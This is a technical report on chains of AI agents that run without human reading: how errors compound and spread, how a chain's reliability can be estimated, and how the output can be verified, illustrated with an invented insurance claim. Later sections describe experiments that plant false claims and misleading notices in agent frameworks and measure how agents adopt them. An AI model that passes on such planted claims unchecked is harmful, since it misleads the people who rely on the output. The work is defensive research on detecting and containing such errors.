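# Chains of AI systems that run without human review: how errors spread and how the output can be verified

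## What a chain of AI calls is, and where the human reviewer used to be

A chain of AI calls, or pipeline, is a set of AI systems in which the output of one becomes input to another. The systems are usually large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. This training lets them follow written instructions and produce summaries, decisions, letters and computer code. Each call sends text to a model and gets text back. In a chain, ordinary software puts that text into the next call, often without anyone reading it first. Companies build chains to answer customers, write and test software and process paperwork, and the customer sees only the final output.

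Someone who asks one model a question can check the answer against the question. That check is weaker at the end of a chain, because the last model answered a question that another model wrote. Its answer may fit its input perfectly and still be wrong, and the cause may be several steps earlier, in text that no person has seen.

### Agents, handoffs, harnesses and traces

The word "agent" is used loosely. Here it means a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. The model reads a task, requests an action such as a database query, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or the surrounding software stops it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report supported by the Australian government, reserves the word for systems that choose their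 own next step. It distinguishes these from "LLM workflows", in which a programmer sets the order of the calls beforehand. According to the report, workflows have some of the same failures, including error cascades, so anyone verifying a chain's output still has to check for them when the chain contains no agents in the strict sense.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize the agent's loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The agent's history h is its task plus everything it has done and observed so far. The agent picks an action α = π(h), where π is a decision rule that the language model supplies. The environment returns an observation o = E(α), and the software appends the pair (α, o) to h. A lone agent has one history, and each step can draw on all of it until it outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, at which point the software cuts it. When there are two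 agents, each has its own history, and the second gets information about the first one's work only through messages, which Kim and colleagues describe as a lossy compression of the shared context.

The point where that message passes is called a handoff, and intermediate output is anything the chain produces that the final user never sees. Earlier steps in the chain are upstream, and later ones are downstream. Even handoffs that go well use extra tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Building multi-agent systems*, guidance from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because they summarize results for handoffs. A summary also leaves things out, and the upstream model chooses what to omit before anyone knows what the downstream model will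 need.

The harness is the ordinary software around the models. It builds their inputs, runs their tools and determines when a run stops. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes one used by agents that classify suspicious email. That harness gives each agent access to models, monitors it, retries a call when a model fails temporarily, and switches to a fallback model if the failures continue. Two runs of the same agent may therefore have used different models. Only a trace, the stored record of the calls, messages and tool results in one run, would show this, and the people building the harness have to decide to keep one.

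### Who passes messages to whom

Topology is the pattern of connections between the systems. The simplest is a fixed sequence, in which A passes to B and B to C in an order that a programmer chose. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into four "canonical settings", but none exactly matches a fixed sequence, because they count it as a workflow. Their baseline setting is the single agent equivalent, in which one agent does the whole job. They include it because any larger system has the single agent's failures as well as its own.

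In the orchestrator pattern, one agent divides the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. Reid and colleagues call this a centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates. Kim and colleagues, who also call it "centralized", list what the orchestrator's policy has to specify: how to combine the results, whether the orchestrator may overrule a worker, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop. Workers generally can't see the full task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so a worker given a badly defined subtask has little evidence that anything is wrong with it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of one model, as a product that works roughly this way.

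Workers can also run in parallel with no contact, each sending its result to a common collection point. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the collection point joins the results without comparing them, although people often assume that parallel workers check one another. Reid and colleagues do not treat this pattern as a separate setting, but they note that voting among agents or averaging their outputs can correct individual errors, which requires a component that does the voting or averaging.

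The Gradient Institute's scheme divides systems whose agents exchange messages freely as peers into two settings, according to the agents' goals. In a collaborative swarm, the agents share a single goal and work towards it through discussion. Reid and colleagues consider such swarms highly susceptible to groupthink. In a distributed autonomous task force, each agent has its own lasting job, as when separate human-resources, finance and IT agents coordinate over a new employee, and the agents may have to discover one another. Kim and colleagues also define a hybrid, in which an orchestrator's workers also have limited contact with one another.

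Finally, some agents start other agents while they run. Epoch AI notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, delegates subtasks to subagents. This most resembles the canonical orchestrator setting, nested inside itself, except that the number of agents isn't known in advance. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a forum summary of experiments at Anthropic, reports that current agents start subagents easily but don't treat other agents as peers with their own goals. If that holds up, current models are least ready for peer topologies.

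Kim and colleagues measured how much communication each arrangement adds compared with a single agent: 58% for independent parallel workers, 263% for peers, 285% for an orchestrator with workers and 515% for the hybrid. All of this added communication is intermediate output. The figures come from 2025 models on particular benchmark tasks, so the ranking is more useful than the exact percentages. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) says that teams have chosen patterns because the patterns sounded sophisticated, and recommends starting with the simplest one that could work.

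### An insurance claim without readers

This report uses an invented insurance claim as its example throughout. A pipe bursts in a house on 3 April 2026. The owner fills in a claim form, writes the date as 03/04/2026, and attaches photographs and a plumber's invoice for £4,800. Her cover began on 1 April and her policy limits burst-pipe claims to £4,000, so the correct payment is £4,000.

The insurer handles the claim with four agents in a fixed sequence. People used to sit where the agents now are.

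| Step | What it receives | What it passes on | What a person used to read there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Form, invoice, photographs | A short record: date, cause, amount | A clerk read the papers and typed the record |
| Assessor | The record and the policy | A decision and a sum | A claims handler read the record with the file open beside it |
| Letter writer | The decision and the sum | A letter to the owner | The handler read the letter before signing it |
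| Payment agent | The sum and the bank details | A transfer | An accounts clerk compared the sum with the file |

None of these people had checking as their main job, but they checked as they read the documents for their work. A clerk who typed the wrong date might notice that it conflicted with the plumber's invoice. The handler had the original form within reach and could telephone the owner. The procedures manual probably mentioned none of this, so an insurer that automates the office from the manual will reproduce each task but lose the comparisons that people made in passing. In the new chain, only the document reader receives the form. The assessor works from the record, and the letter writer works from the assessor's decision.

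The insurer might keep one person at the end of the chain to read letters before they go out. She could catch a rude tone or a missing paragraph, but she could catch a wrong date only if she had the form and a reason to look at it.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a chain "works" may be asking whether the final output is correct, whether each step was correct, or whether a person can understand why the chain produced that output. These questions can have different answers for the same claim.

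Suppose the document reader swaps two digits and records the invoice as £8,400. The assessor applies the £4,000 limit and approves £4,000. The owner still receives the correct amount because of the limit, so an audit of payments alone would miss the error. When the same error turns an invoice of £1,200 into £2,100, which is below the limit, the insurer overpays by £900. Whether a test of final outputs alone catches the error therefore depends on which claims it includes.

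Now suppose the document reader gets the amount right but reads 03/04/2026 in the American order, as 4 March. The assessor sees a loss four weeks before cover began and declines the claim. The letter writer explains the refusal, citing the right clause of the policy, and the payment agent pays nothing. Every step after the document reader is valid given its input, but the owner is wrongly denied £4,000. The insurer could have the assessor repeat its reasoning ten times over the same record and find no fault in it, because the error is in the recorded date.

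Reid and colleagues give a similar example. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads a bar chart, and the agents that order materials, schedule the factory and arrange shipping all depend on its forecast. They argue that a human colleague might question a dubious figure, whereas an LLM agent typically accepts it as a valid premise. They present this as a general description and give no measured rate.

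People may also be unable to understand a decision that was made correctly. Say all four agents do their work properly and the owner receives her £4,000, with a letter that states only the sum. She asks why she didn't get £4,800. If the assessor passed on only "approve, £4,000" and the harness kept nothing else, the insurer's staff can't tell whether the assessor applied the limit or deducted £800 for wear and tear. They can ask the assessor model afterwards, but it will generate a new answer, which may not describe what happened in the run.

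An auditor needs the true facts of the claim to judge the payment. To judge the steps, she also needs the input and output of every handoff. To explain the result, she needs some record of which facts and rules the assessor actually used.

### Why a wrong sentence gets through

Errors in ordinary software tend to be easy to notice. If a conventional program leaves the date blank, or sends a word where the next program needs a number, the next program usually stops with an error message that shows where the problem is. Programmers arrange for this by declaring the type of each value, so that a mismatch can't go unnoticed. A harness can check the records in a chain in the same way, rejecting any that has no date or an amount below zero.

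The misread claim passes all of these checks. "2026-03-04" is a real past date in the right format, and £8,400 is a positive number. They are wrong only because they don't match a paper document that the format check never reads. Free text is even harder to check, because "the damage falls within the policy" and "the damage falls outside the policy" are both grammatical and similar in length, but lead to opposite payment decisions. Retries don't help either, because a harness retries calls that visibly fail and treats a wrong answer that arrives on time in the right format as a success.

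Conventional programs also make silent mistakes. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula prints a wrong total without warning, but it will normally print the same wrong total whenever it gets the same input, so the error only has to be found once. Language models are less predictable. Reid and colleagues note that random sampling can produce different responses under identical conditions, that models are sensitive to small changes of wording, and that a model can handle expert work and then fail at something that looks easier. An assessor's correct handling of one claim is therefore only weak evidence that it will handle the next one correctly.

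### How much of this is already running

Surveys measure the use of AI agents more often than the use of chains. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's survey of companies (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants. It defines an agent as a system that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously, which covers both single agents and chains. Its industry breakdown includes only 44 people in insurance, too few to conclude much about offices like the one in the example.

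A Deloitte survey suggests that coordinated systems are still a minority practice, even among companies that use agents. Of the 501 executives surveyed, according to Inc. Russia, about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were testing a small number.

How often a person stays involved is harder to measure. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% of use on its chat site. That suggests people drop out of the exchange when software makes the calls, although the figures don't show whether anyone read the results afterwards. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper, and notes that present institutions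 are built on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. The forecast comes from a company that sells agents, but the company's own operations make it somewhat more credible.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic figures showing that, in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect, making more than a billion decisions over the month, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checked activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a human. Anthropic says that people also supervise the work Claude leads and that no area it measured is fully autonomous. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own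 code* had already described human code review as the constraint inside the company.

Outside the AI laboratories, Abnormal AI's email agents completed about 77,800 investigations a day between 29 September and 28 October 2026, by the company's count. If each investigation took one minute to read, reading them all would take about 160 people working eight hours a day.

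## Estimating the reliability of a chain before trusting it

An insurer that can't read every claim can still estimate how many its chain will get wrong. The usual way to start is to test each step separately and multiply the success rates.

### The product rule

Suppose a chain has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and the output is right only if every step is right. If the steps fail independently, the output is right with probability pⁿ. With ten steps that are each right 95% of the time, the output is right about 60% of the time. With a hundred steps at 99%, it is right about 37% of the time. The insurer's four agents, at 95% each, would get about 81% of claims right.

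By the same formula, the chain's chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 14 steps when p is 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% is hard to see in a test of single steps, but it allows a chain about ten times as long.

Independence between steps matters less than people tend to assume. The exact probability that a chain is right is the product of each step's probability of being right given that all the earlier steps were right. An insurer that tests each agent on a separate sample of claims gets slightly different numbers, because some claims are harder for every agent. In a ten-step chain, for example, each step might always be right on the easy half of the claims and right 90% of the time on the hard half. Each agent then averages 95%, and multiplying those averages predicts that the chain will be right 60% of the time.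 The true figure is about 67%, the average of 100% on the easy half and 35% on the hard half. Multiplying the averages therefore underestimates the chain's overall accuracy, but a hard claim still has a 65% chance of a mistake, and an insurer that tested mostly easy claims wouldn't find that out.

The rule also assumes that every error reaches the final output. That is false even for the invented claim, where the £4,000 policy limit hides a misread invoice of £8,400. Later steps can also correct earlier errors.

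### Adding repair

Let a be the probability that the work is right before a step. The harm rate h is the probability that the step spoils a correct input, and the repair rate r is the probability that it corrects a wrong one. Accuracy after the step is then

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts correct inputs that stay correct, and the second counts wrong inputs that the step fixes. If r is zero, the formula reduces to the product rule, with p = 1 − h.

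With a harm rate of h = 0.05 and a repair rate of r = 0.20, a chain that starts with a correct input is 95% accurate after one step, 91% after two and 81% after ten. Without repair, accuracy after ten steps would be 60%. After a hundred steps, it is 80% with repair and below 1% without. Accuracy levels off because each step has more wrong work to fix as errors accumulate. The accuracy, a, stops changing when steps introduce errors as often as they fix them, so that ah = (1 − a)r and a = r/(r + h). This limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so either halving the harm rate or doubling the repair rate would raise it from 80% to 89%.

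The weak assumption is that one repair rate covers every kind of error. The insurer's assessor might well detect a sum that doesn't add up, but it never receives the claim form, so its repair rate for a misread date is close to zero. Errors that no later step can detect still follow the product rule. If each step introduces such an error in 1% of runs, about 63% of runs through a hundred-step chain will contain at least one, no matter how well later steps repair other errors.

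### Repair and harm in a three-step chain

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often later steps repaired or spoiled earlier work. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw that answer and solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Every stage had to choose a letter, so Barrak could check each intermediate answer against the key. The study tested eight arrangements of three models on 673 questions covering logic, code and school examinations. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls 3.5 in one place and 4 in another. All three are now old, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the results.

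| Model | Role | Runs in which it repaired a wrong answer | Runs in which it spoiled a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | Executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | Critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These percentages can't be used directly in the formula because they are shares of all runs, whereas r is a share of wrong inputs only. Barrak labels them as aggregated across all experiments, but they match the error counts for the examination questions alone. On that benchmark, 377 of 2,104 runs were wrong after the planner, 287 after the executor and 228 after the critic. The table implies that the executors repaired 101 of the 377 wrong answers and spoiled 11 of the 1,727 right ones, while the critics repaired 78 of 287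 and spoiled 19 of 1,817. So r is about 27% at both stages, and h is 0.6% for executors and 1.0% for critics.

Claude's 10.01% is also partly due to its position. It sometimes followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and so had more mistakes to find, while Gemini as executor never followed GPT-4o. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over its arrangements, Claude still repaired about half of the wrong answers it received as executor, compared with about one in seven for Gemini and one in twelve for GPT-4o. An insurer comparing two candidate assessors should give both the same wrong records, so that neither has more mistakes to find.

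With the overall rates, the formula's result would level off at 96% to 98%. A longer chain probably wouldn't reach that level, because errors that survive two reviews are likely to be ones that models have trouble detecting. At least 198 of the 228 final errors were already in the planner's answer. Barrak's setting also favours repair, because every stage saw the original question and could work it out again. In the insurance chain, only the document reader could do that.

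The study's largest gain must have come mostly from how the first call was set up, though Barrak credits structured handoffs. When Claude filled all three roles, accuracy on the coding questions rose from 61% to 98% in the structured chains, but Claude's answers as planner were already about 96% right in those chains before any handoff. On the examination questions, Gemini alone scored 92.4%, and three Gemini calls in a structured chain scored 93.5%.

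### From steps to minutes

The product rule requires a known number of steps, which isn't fixed when an agent chooses its own. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it, then fits a curve of an agent's success rate against that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

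Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation for the shape of these curves. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/T), so doubling the length squares the success rate. Setting success to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it.

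A constant failure rate would also suggest that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes. Ord presented the constant rate as a rough pattern in one set of tasks and asked for a formal test.

METR's measured ratios of 80% horizon to 50% horizon are lower than 0.322. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Ord thought the difference between 0.322 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio is harder to reconcile with 0.322. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09.

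### What a ratio of 0.09 could mean

Some of the gap may be noise. A METR (2026) note on the limits of time horizons gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. They were wider for Opus 4.5 because the model was starting to exhaust the benchmark, and the note's author had "no idea" whether its true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The lower end of the model's 50% estimate was 1 hour 49 minutes, and 27 minutes is a quarter of that. But noise alone would push some ratios above 0.322 and others below it, and the models in the 2025 paper fell below.

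Agents may instead become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when a failure rate changes over time. The probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate as his best guess.

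Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this account neatly either. A Weibull curve needs a k of about 0.48 to produce a ratio of 0.09, and Ord had expected a value close to the human one. Hamilton's refit gave Opus 4.5 a k similar to that of other AI models, which left Ord "pretty puzzled". The Weibull curve and METR's own curve each fitted better for seven of the fourteen models.

The gap could also come from differences between tasks, since two jobs that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the successes on long tasks come mostly from tasks with low rates, and the combined curve flattens as though the rate were falling.

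How far this moves the 80% horizon is in dispute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) modelled the spread in difficulty and estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do a typical 21-minute task with 80% reliability, but that a task picked at random would have to be 0.8 minutes long for the same reliability. A commenter who called METR's analysis "ours" replied that METR's curve already includes all the tasks at each length, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed it. For a model that the commenter took to be Opus 4.5, the thread gives 80% horizons of about 5, 42 and 110 minutes, all from much the same data. METR's figure in that exchange, 42 minutes, is about 15% of 4 hours 49 minutes.

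### Running the same task twice

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves can't show whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises within each task, however much data goes into them. A curve of METR's type is compatible with all three whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09, well below that threshold. So the falling rates that Hamilton and Ord inferred may reflect only the mixture of tasks.

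Repeated runs of the same task can show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which the curve does not show. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed half of the time. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent, so much of the failure is concentrated in particular tasks.

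Under Zhao's assumptions, the rate of double success also gives an estimate of k. No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data release, the estimates pointed to a rising failure rate, which is what compounding errors would produce. Most of the ten leading models in the newer release also showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

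This is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. The method assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which the data can't confirm. A rising rate could also mean that a task's difficulty for agents grows faster than the time it takes people. So the paper is stronger evidence against a falling rate than for a rising one.

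Experiments that vary the length of one task would test the question more directly. Zhao cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026), which studies long execution, as a controlled study of this kind. Zhao also suggests giving agents increasingly long portions of the same task and deliberately inserting errors. This could separate the effect of task difficulty from that of self-conditioning, in which an agent makes more mistakes because its history contains earlier ones.

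If failures are tied to particular insurance claims, the insurer should learn to recognise those claims, and splitting the work into shorter stretches won't help much. If the failure rate rises as the work gets longer, shorter stretches that each start with a fresh history might help, as long as the handoff doesn't carry over old errors.

### Measuring at the reliability that the work requires

An insurer needs each step to be right far more than 80% of the time, and horizon curves give little guidance at that level. Kwa and colleagues said they couldn't confidently measure horizons even at 95%. Estimates of the task length at which Opus 4.5 would be 99% reliable vary widely with the curve assumed, and none should go into a business plan. A constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes give about four minutes. Extending METR's curve through the original 50% and 80% estimates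 gives about seven seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives between two and three seconds.

The insurer can test its own claims instead. If a step handles 300 randomly chosen claims without an error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the step's error rate on such claims is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims without an error. By the product rule, a chain of four steps, each with a 1% error rate, would be about 96% reliable.

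Running the same 300 claims through the whole chain is better, because it measures the chain's error rate directly and accounts for any errors that later steps correct. Someone first has to determine the right payment for each claim, which is probably most of the work. Running each claim several times adds little work and shows whether the failures are scattered or recur on the same claims.

### Whether dividing the work helps

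So far this section has assumed a chain, but the insurer could also give the whole file to one agent. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same prompts and tools and a matched token budget averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations across five arrangements, up to nine models and six benchmarks.

On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. The study's headline figure of 80.8% is this gain in relative terms. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, with relative drops of 39% to 70%. Teams of independent workers did worst, scoring 17.0% against the single agent's 56.8%. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

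The difference seems to come from how the tasks divide. In the financial work, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings, and the orchestrator combined what they found. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. The token budget was fixed, so this coordination left fewer tokens for the task.

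Teams also helped less where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues regard this as their most robust finding. Their regression picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. It was much weaker at predicting actual success rates, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explained a little over a third of the variation. A simple version using only model capability, number of tools and number of agents reached 0.360. The study can help someone choose between designs, but it can't be used to determine how reliable a particular chain is.

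The study also did not test a fixed sequence like the insurer's. Its planning result suggests that splitting up work can hurt performance when the parts depend on one another. Processing the insurance claim is work of that kind, but the drop in performance may not be the same size.

### What 17.2× and 4.4× measure

The study is also often quoted as finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator reduces this to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that a team of independent agents gives 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent, because the average single agent in the study failed about half of the time, and a team could at most roughly double that.

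Kim and colleagues define two kinds of error amplification. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's failure rate. They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, although the paper's average success rates give 1.18 for independent workers and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures. The researchers estimated them from the tokens in records of the runs. Section 4.4 of the paper reports 95% intervals of 14.3 to 20.1 and 3.8 to 5.0 for the two figures, but the main text gives no formula for recomputing them.

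The independent workers in this study never exchanged messages, and the paper records no coordination failures for them. The 17.2 figure therefore can't measure mistakes spreading from one worker to the next, although people tend to read it that way.

In the regression, the trace-level factor didn't predict performance on its own (p = 0.658). It interacted significantly with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022), which would mean that amplification does more damage where one agent already performs well, but the interaction wasn't significant after the paper corrected for testing many predictors at once. The regression could also easily have missed a real effect of errors spreading between agents, because Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement a single value of the factor and used it on every benchmark, so the 260 configurations contain only five different values.

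The insurer would learn more from repeating the study's comparison than from using its multipliers. It could give a single agent the form, the invoice and the policy together, with the same token budget as the chain, and run both on the same 300 claims. The single agent would at least have the original date in its input when it decided whether the policy applied.

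## How an error passes from one agent to the next

In the insurance chain, the misread date changes form at every handoff. The document reader records 4 March instead of 3 April, the assessor declines the claim because of that date, and the letter writer turns the decision into a paragraph about when the policy started. The letter may not include the wrong date, in which case searching for it would find nothing.

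### Repeating a claim and relying on it

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the spread of an error as adoption. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if removing or negating the claim in its input would invalidate its conclusion. The refusal letter relies on the wrong date in this second way, because changing the date to 3 April would remove the reason for refusing.

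An agent can also repeat a claim without adopting it. An assessor that wrote "the record gives 4 March, which looks wrong" would be repeating the date to question it. A program that searched the messages for the false date would flag this assessor and miss the refusal letter. To test for reliance directly, the insurer can rerun the agent with a different date and see whether its decision changes.

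Xie and colleagues also distinguish factuality errors, which contradict the truth as the task defines it, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the evidence the agent received or have no support in it. The document reader makes both, since its date is false and doesn't match the form. The assessor's refusal is factually wrong but faithful to the record it was given. An assessor that paid £4,800 despite the £4,000 limit would make a faithfulness error. If the insurer compared each agent's output only with that agent's own input, it could catch the document reader's mistake and the overpayment, but not the assessor's mistaken refusal.

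A handoff can also introduce an error through its wording, even when the facts are right. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had language models with different roles assess invented loan applications in turn. They report that a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" led models acting as risk managers later in the chain to suspect a hidden problem, and that denials rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data. They don't describe how they made this comparison, so the figure is weak evidence, but the example shows how an accurate summary could still change a decision.

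### A model of spread

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a single false claim in much the same way as epidemiologists model an infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The transmission rate β is the probability that an upstream agent which has adopted the claim passes it to a given receiver in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim, for whatever reason. The update rule is

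s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))]

The first term covers agents that had already adopted the claim and keep it. In the second term, the product over every agent j whose messages agent i reads is the probability that none of them passes the claim on, so the square bracket is the probability that at least one does. With β at 0.37, an agent that reads messages from one affected agent has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in a round, rising to 84% if it reads messages from four. The 84% figure holds only if the four exposures are independent, which is doubtful if all four messages come from the same model.

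Coverage is the average of s_i(t) over all agents. Xie and colleagues say that a system has reached false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

While few agents have adopted the claim, 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1, so the square bracket is close to β times the sum of the upstream probabilities. The claim then becomes more common from round to round if βρ(A) is greater than δ. A is the table of who reads whom, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Roughly, ρ(A) is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. If five agents all read one another, every message has four readers and ρ(A) is 4. In a hub with four workers, a message goes to four agents on one step and back to one on the next, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps and ρ(A) is 2.

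Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to runs with five agents. The last two columns of the table follow from the networks they describe.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Final coverage | ρ(A) | βρ(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% | 2 | 1.34 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 |
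| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 | 1.48 |

The range for the chain with return links arises because Xie and colleagues added each link at random, with a probability of 30%.

### Why the growth condition fails for a one-way chain

In the one-way chain, agent 1 writes to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and so on, with no feedback. Every route ends after at most four handoffs, so ρ(A) is zero. This is below 0.005, so the condition predicts that an error won't grow, yet the chain reached 92% coverage.

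The model is consistent here because the condition describes whether an error can keep multiplying as messages circulate, while in a five-agent chain the error only has to get through four handoffs. If the first agent has the claim and each handoff transmits it with probability 0.92, it reaches the last agent 72% of the time in a single pass, and on average 85% of the agents have it. Further rounds give the later agents more chances to pick it up. An insurer with a fixed sequence should therefore ignore βρ(A) and multiply the transmission rates along the chain, as in the product rule. The condition is more useful for groups of agents that reply to one another, though even there Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

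The fitted values need similar caution. The false claim was a random codeword, and an agent counted as affected only if it copied the codeword exactly. The 0.92 is therefore a rate of repetition, although the paper defines adoption as more than repetition. An assessor could be more or less likely to rely on a wrong date than these agents were to repeat a codeword. Xie and colleagues also started every simulated agent at the coverage they observed after the first round, so the fit leaves out the error's initial spread. They fitted two parameters to four points per arrangement, which makes a close fit easy to get.

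The model fitted less well when the planted text concerned the actual task, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword. Two software frameworks that both pass work down a chain had transmission rates of 0.99 and 0.59, so something besides the shape of the network must also affect how readily errors pass.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of one agent in each of six frameworks. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the frameworks, and 89% had in the sixth. Some of the teams included a reviewer, but the reviewers probably had little reason to doubt the notice and nothing to check it against. In two frameworks with a hub, an error planted in the hub reached every agent, while the same error planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework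 and 16% in the other.

Xie and colleagues also argue that false consensus becomes harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of wrong material had built up, respectively. More wrong material will almost always have built up by a later step, so these numbers don't show that the agents resisted correction more. Correcting the error later does take more work, though, because someone has to find and redo whatever relied on it.

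### Tracking each claim between agents

Xie and colleagues built a defence that sits between the agents and leaves their connections unchanged. It splits each message into small claims and compares them with a graph of claims that it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the confirmed ones goes through. If a claim contradicts them, the defence stops the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Many claims do neither, and how the defence handles these depends on its mode. The fastest mode forwards them with a warning tag, the balanced mode checks only those from influential agents such as summarizers, and the strict mode checks them all.

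The test planted one false claim per run in three frameworks. The table gives averages.

| Method | Final result free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracking, fastest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
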